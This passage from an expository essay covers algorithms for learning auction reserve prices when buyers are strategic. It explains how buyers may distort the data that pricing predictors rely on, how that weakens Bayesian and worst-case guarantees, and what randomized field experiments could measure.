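Learning from the first visit is therefore profitable only if w is below 1/3.

### Learning from one impatient buyer

Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, extend this problem to many rounds. They note that many advertising auctions have only one bidder, so the reserve is effectively a posted price. The seller announces its pricing algorithm in advance, and the buyer responds with the best strategy over all the rounds. Amin and colleagues compare the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would earn from an honest buyer.

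One of their algorithms works for a buyer whose value never changes. The price starts at 1, falls by a small percentage after each refusal, and never rises. An impatient buyer soon gains more by buying now than by waiting for the next small reduction. For a buyer with a value of 0.6 who discounts each round by 1%, the seller's loss is at most about 40% of the buyer's total value over a million rounds, and about 4% over 100 million.

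If the buyer's value changes from round to round, the seller can instead test each price on a list for a while, then charge the most profitable one for longer. The test rounds provide data and discourage lying, since a buyer who wants to mislead the seller has to keep refusing good offers.

Neither algorithm works for a patient buyer. Amin and colleagues prove that if the buyer cares about all rounds equally, any pricing algorithm can lose at least 1/12 per round on average, however long it runs. They argue that advertisers are usually less patient than sellers because, for example, an ad is worth most just after someone has looked at the product. That argument is less convincing for a firm that buys the same supplies every month.

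### When other bidders reveal the truth

Competition among bidders can limit distortion even when they are not impatient. *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions* (Kanoria and Nazerzadeh, 2014) considers repeated auctions of items that are either all of high value or all of low value to bidders in general. The bidders know which, but the seller does not. The seller starts with a low reserve and raises it permanently once anyone bids above a threshold that only bidders for high-value items are likely to exceed.

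A bidder who hides a high value keeps the reserve low only until someone else bids above the threshold. In one example with 20 bidders, of whom an average of one takes part in each auction, the mechanism earns 0.935 per auction. The best fixed reserve earns 0.755, and a seller who knew the type of item from the start would earn 0.938. A bidder can gain at most 0.009 per auction by bidding strategically if the others are honest, but a group of bidders who all stayed below the threshold could keep the reserve low indefinitely.

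In *Incentive-Compatible Learning of Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions*, Kanoria and Nazerzadeh (2021) study bidders whose values change from one auction to the next. If the seller uses past bids to update a single reserve price for everyone, bidders have reason to bid less than their values. The paper shows that a seller with at least two bidders can earn nearly the best possible revenue by setting each bidder's reserve from the other bidders' past bids, so that underbidding no longer lowers a bidder's own reserve.

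*Incentive-Aware Learning for Large Markets* (2018), by Alessandro Epasto and colleagues, shows more generally that a designer can learn nearly the best rule from participants' own data if each participant is a small part of the market and manipulation is costly to them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Empirical Revenue Maximization Algorithm with Endogenous Sampling* shows that a few false values can lower the price a seller learns from a sample, but that this effect disappears as the sample grows. For example, if the only past bids are 1 and 0.45, the most profitable price is 1, and the higher bidder could lower it to 0.45 by bidding 0.45. Among thousands of bids, one false bid barely changes the revenue from any price.

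These results protect predictions about a market much better than predictions about a person. The data that make a prediction about a person accurate are often the data that person can most easily distort. For example, a model that estimates what a customer will pay from that customer's own purchases relies on a small sample that the customer fully controls. Sellers can reduce each buyer's influence by pooling data from many buyers or many kinds of item, but Kanoria and Nazerzadeh (2014) warn that pooling can lead to the wrong reserve price.

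### What distortion does to the Bayesian price

Lobel and colleagues treat γ, the error rate, as a fixed property of the predictor. If buyers can influence their predictions, the error rate also depends on how the seller uses them, because buyers gain more from distorting predictions that the seller relies on more. When γ = 0.8, the uniform seller ignores predictions below 0.25, so no buyer pays less than that. When γ = 0.2, the seller follows predictions down to about 0.05. A buyer with a value of 0.6 who could choose their own prediction would gain 0.35 in the first case and 0.55 in the second.

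The resulting errors depend on the buyer's value, so they are not hallucinations. Suppose the seller uses the rule for γ = 0.2 and a random sample of buyers learn how to get a prediction just above 0.05. If about 48% of all buyers do this, the seller earns no more than by ignoring the predictor.

A seller that estimates γ by counting refusals of prices just below the predictions may not notice that buyers are manipulating the model. Buyers who have made the model underestimate them accept these prices, so the refusal rate falls and the predictor appears more reliable. To detect the manipulation, the seller would also have to charge some buyers much more than their predicted value.

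### What distortion does to worst-case guarantees

The worst-case guarantee for the library holds whatever causes the prediction error. Suppose the residents at 0, 2 and 10 kilometres know that the council will train its forecast on a survey, and the resident at 10 moves the predicted site from 5 to 10 by lying in it. The council then builds at 10, which doubles the longest distance but stays within the guarantee. Perfect consistency no longer applies, because the prediction is wrong. The council's rule is truthful only for the reports it collects, so it does not stop residents from lying in the survey.

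Buyers usually want to lower a predicted price, which is less damaging than raising it. In the earlier example with values of 10 and 4, where the seller uses the predicted price half the time, lowering that price from 10 to 5 cuts average revenue from 7 to 4.5, which is still more than the 4 the seller would earn by ignoring the prediction.

The robustness guarantee is weaker when bids become training data. A bidder may then bid below their value today to get a lower price next month. The auction still guarantees a share of the benchmark, but the benchmark depends on bids that are too low. Prasad and colleagues require the seller to fix the price rule before collecting bids, using only past data and public information. This stops a bid from affecting the price in its own auction, but not in later ones.

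### What field data could settle

The field evidence so far is mixed. Michael Ostrovsky and Michael Schwarz raised revenue in a large experiment on Yahoo's search auctions by setting reserves from past bids. According to Kanoria and Nazerzadeh's 2014 paper, Ostrovsky and Schwarz left the highest bid in each auction out of their estimates to reduce the incentive to bid low, but did not formally analyse the effect. Amin and colleagues cite a study by Benjamin Edelman and Ostrovsky that found that bidders in search auctions bid strategically, which reduced the seller's revenue.

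A platform could measure distortion directly by randomly dividing its regular bidders into two groups. It would set reserves for the first group partly from each bidder's own past bids, and for the second only from other people's bids. It would tell each group which rule applied to it, then compare the two groups' bids on similar items over several months. If the first group bid less, the difference would measure how much bidders were distorting the data. Revenue would be a poor measure if both groups took part in the same auctions, because one group's reserves affect what the other pays.

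The platform should also compare prediction errors for new and returning buyers, before and after it starts using the predictions to set prices. If underestimates became more common only among returning buyers who had learned how the system worked, a fixed γ would be the wrong model. If the errors stayed the same in both groups, the seller could rely more on past error rates, at least until buyers found a new way to influence the predictions.
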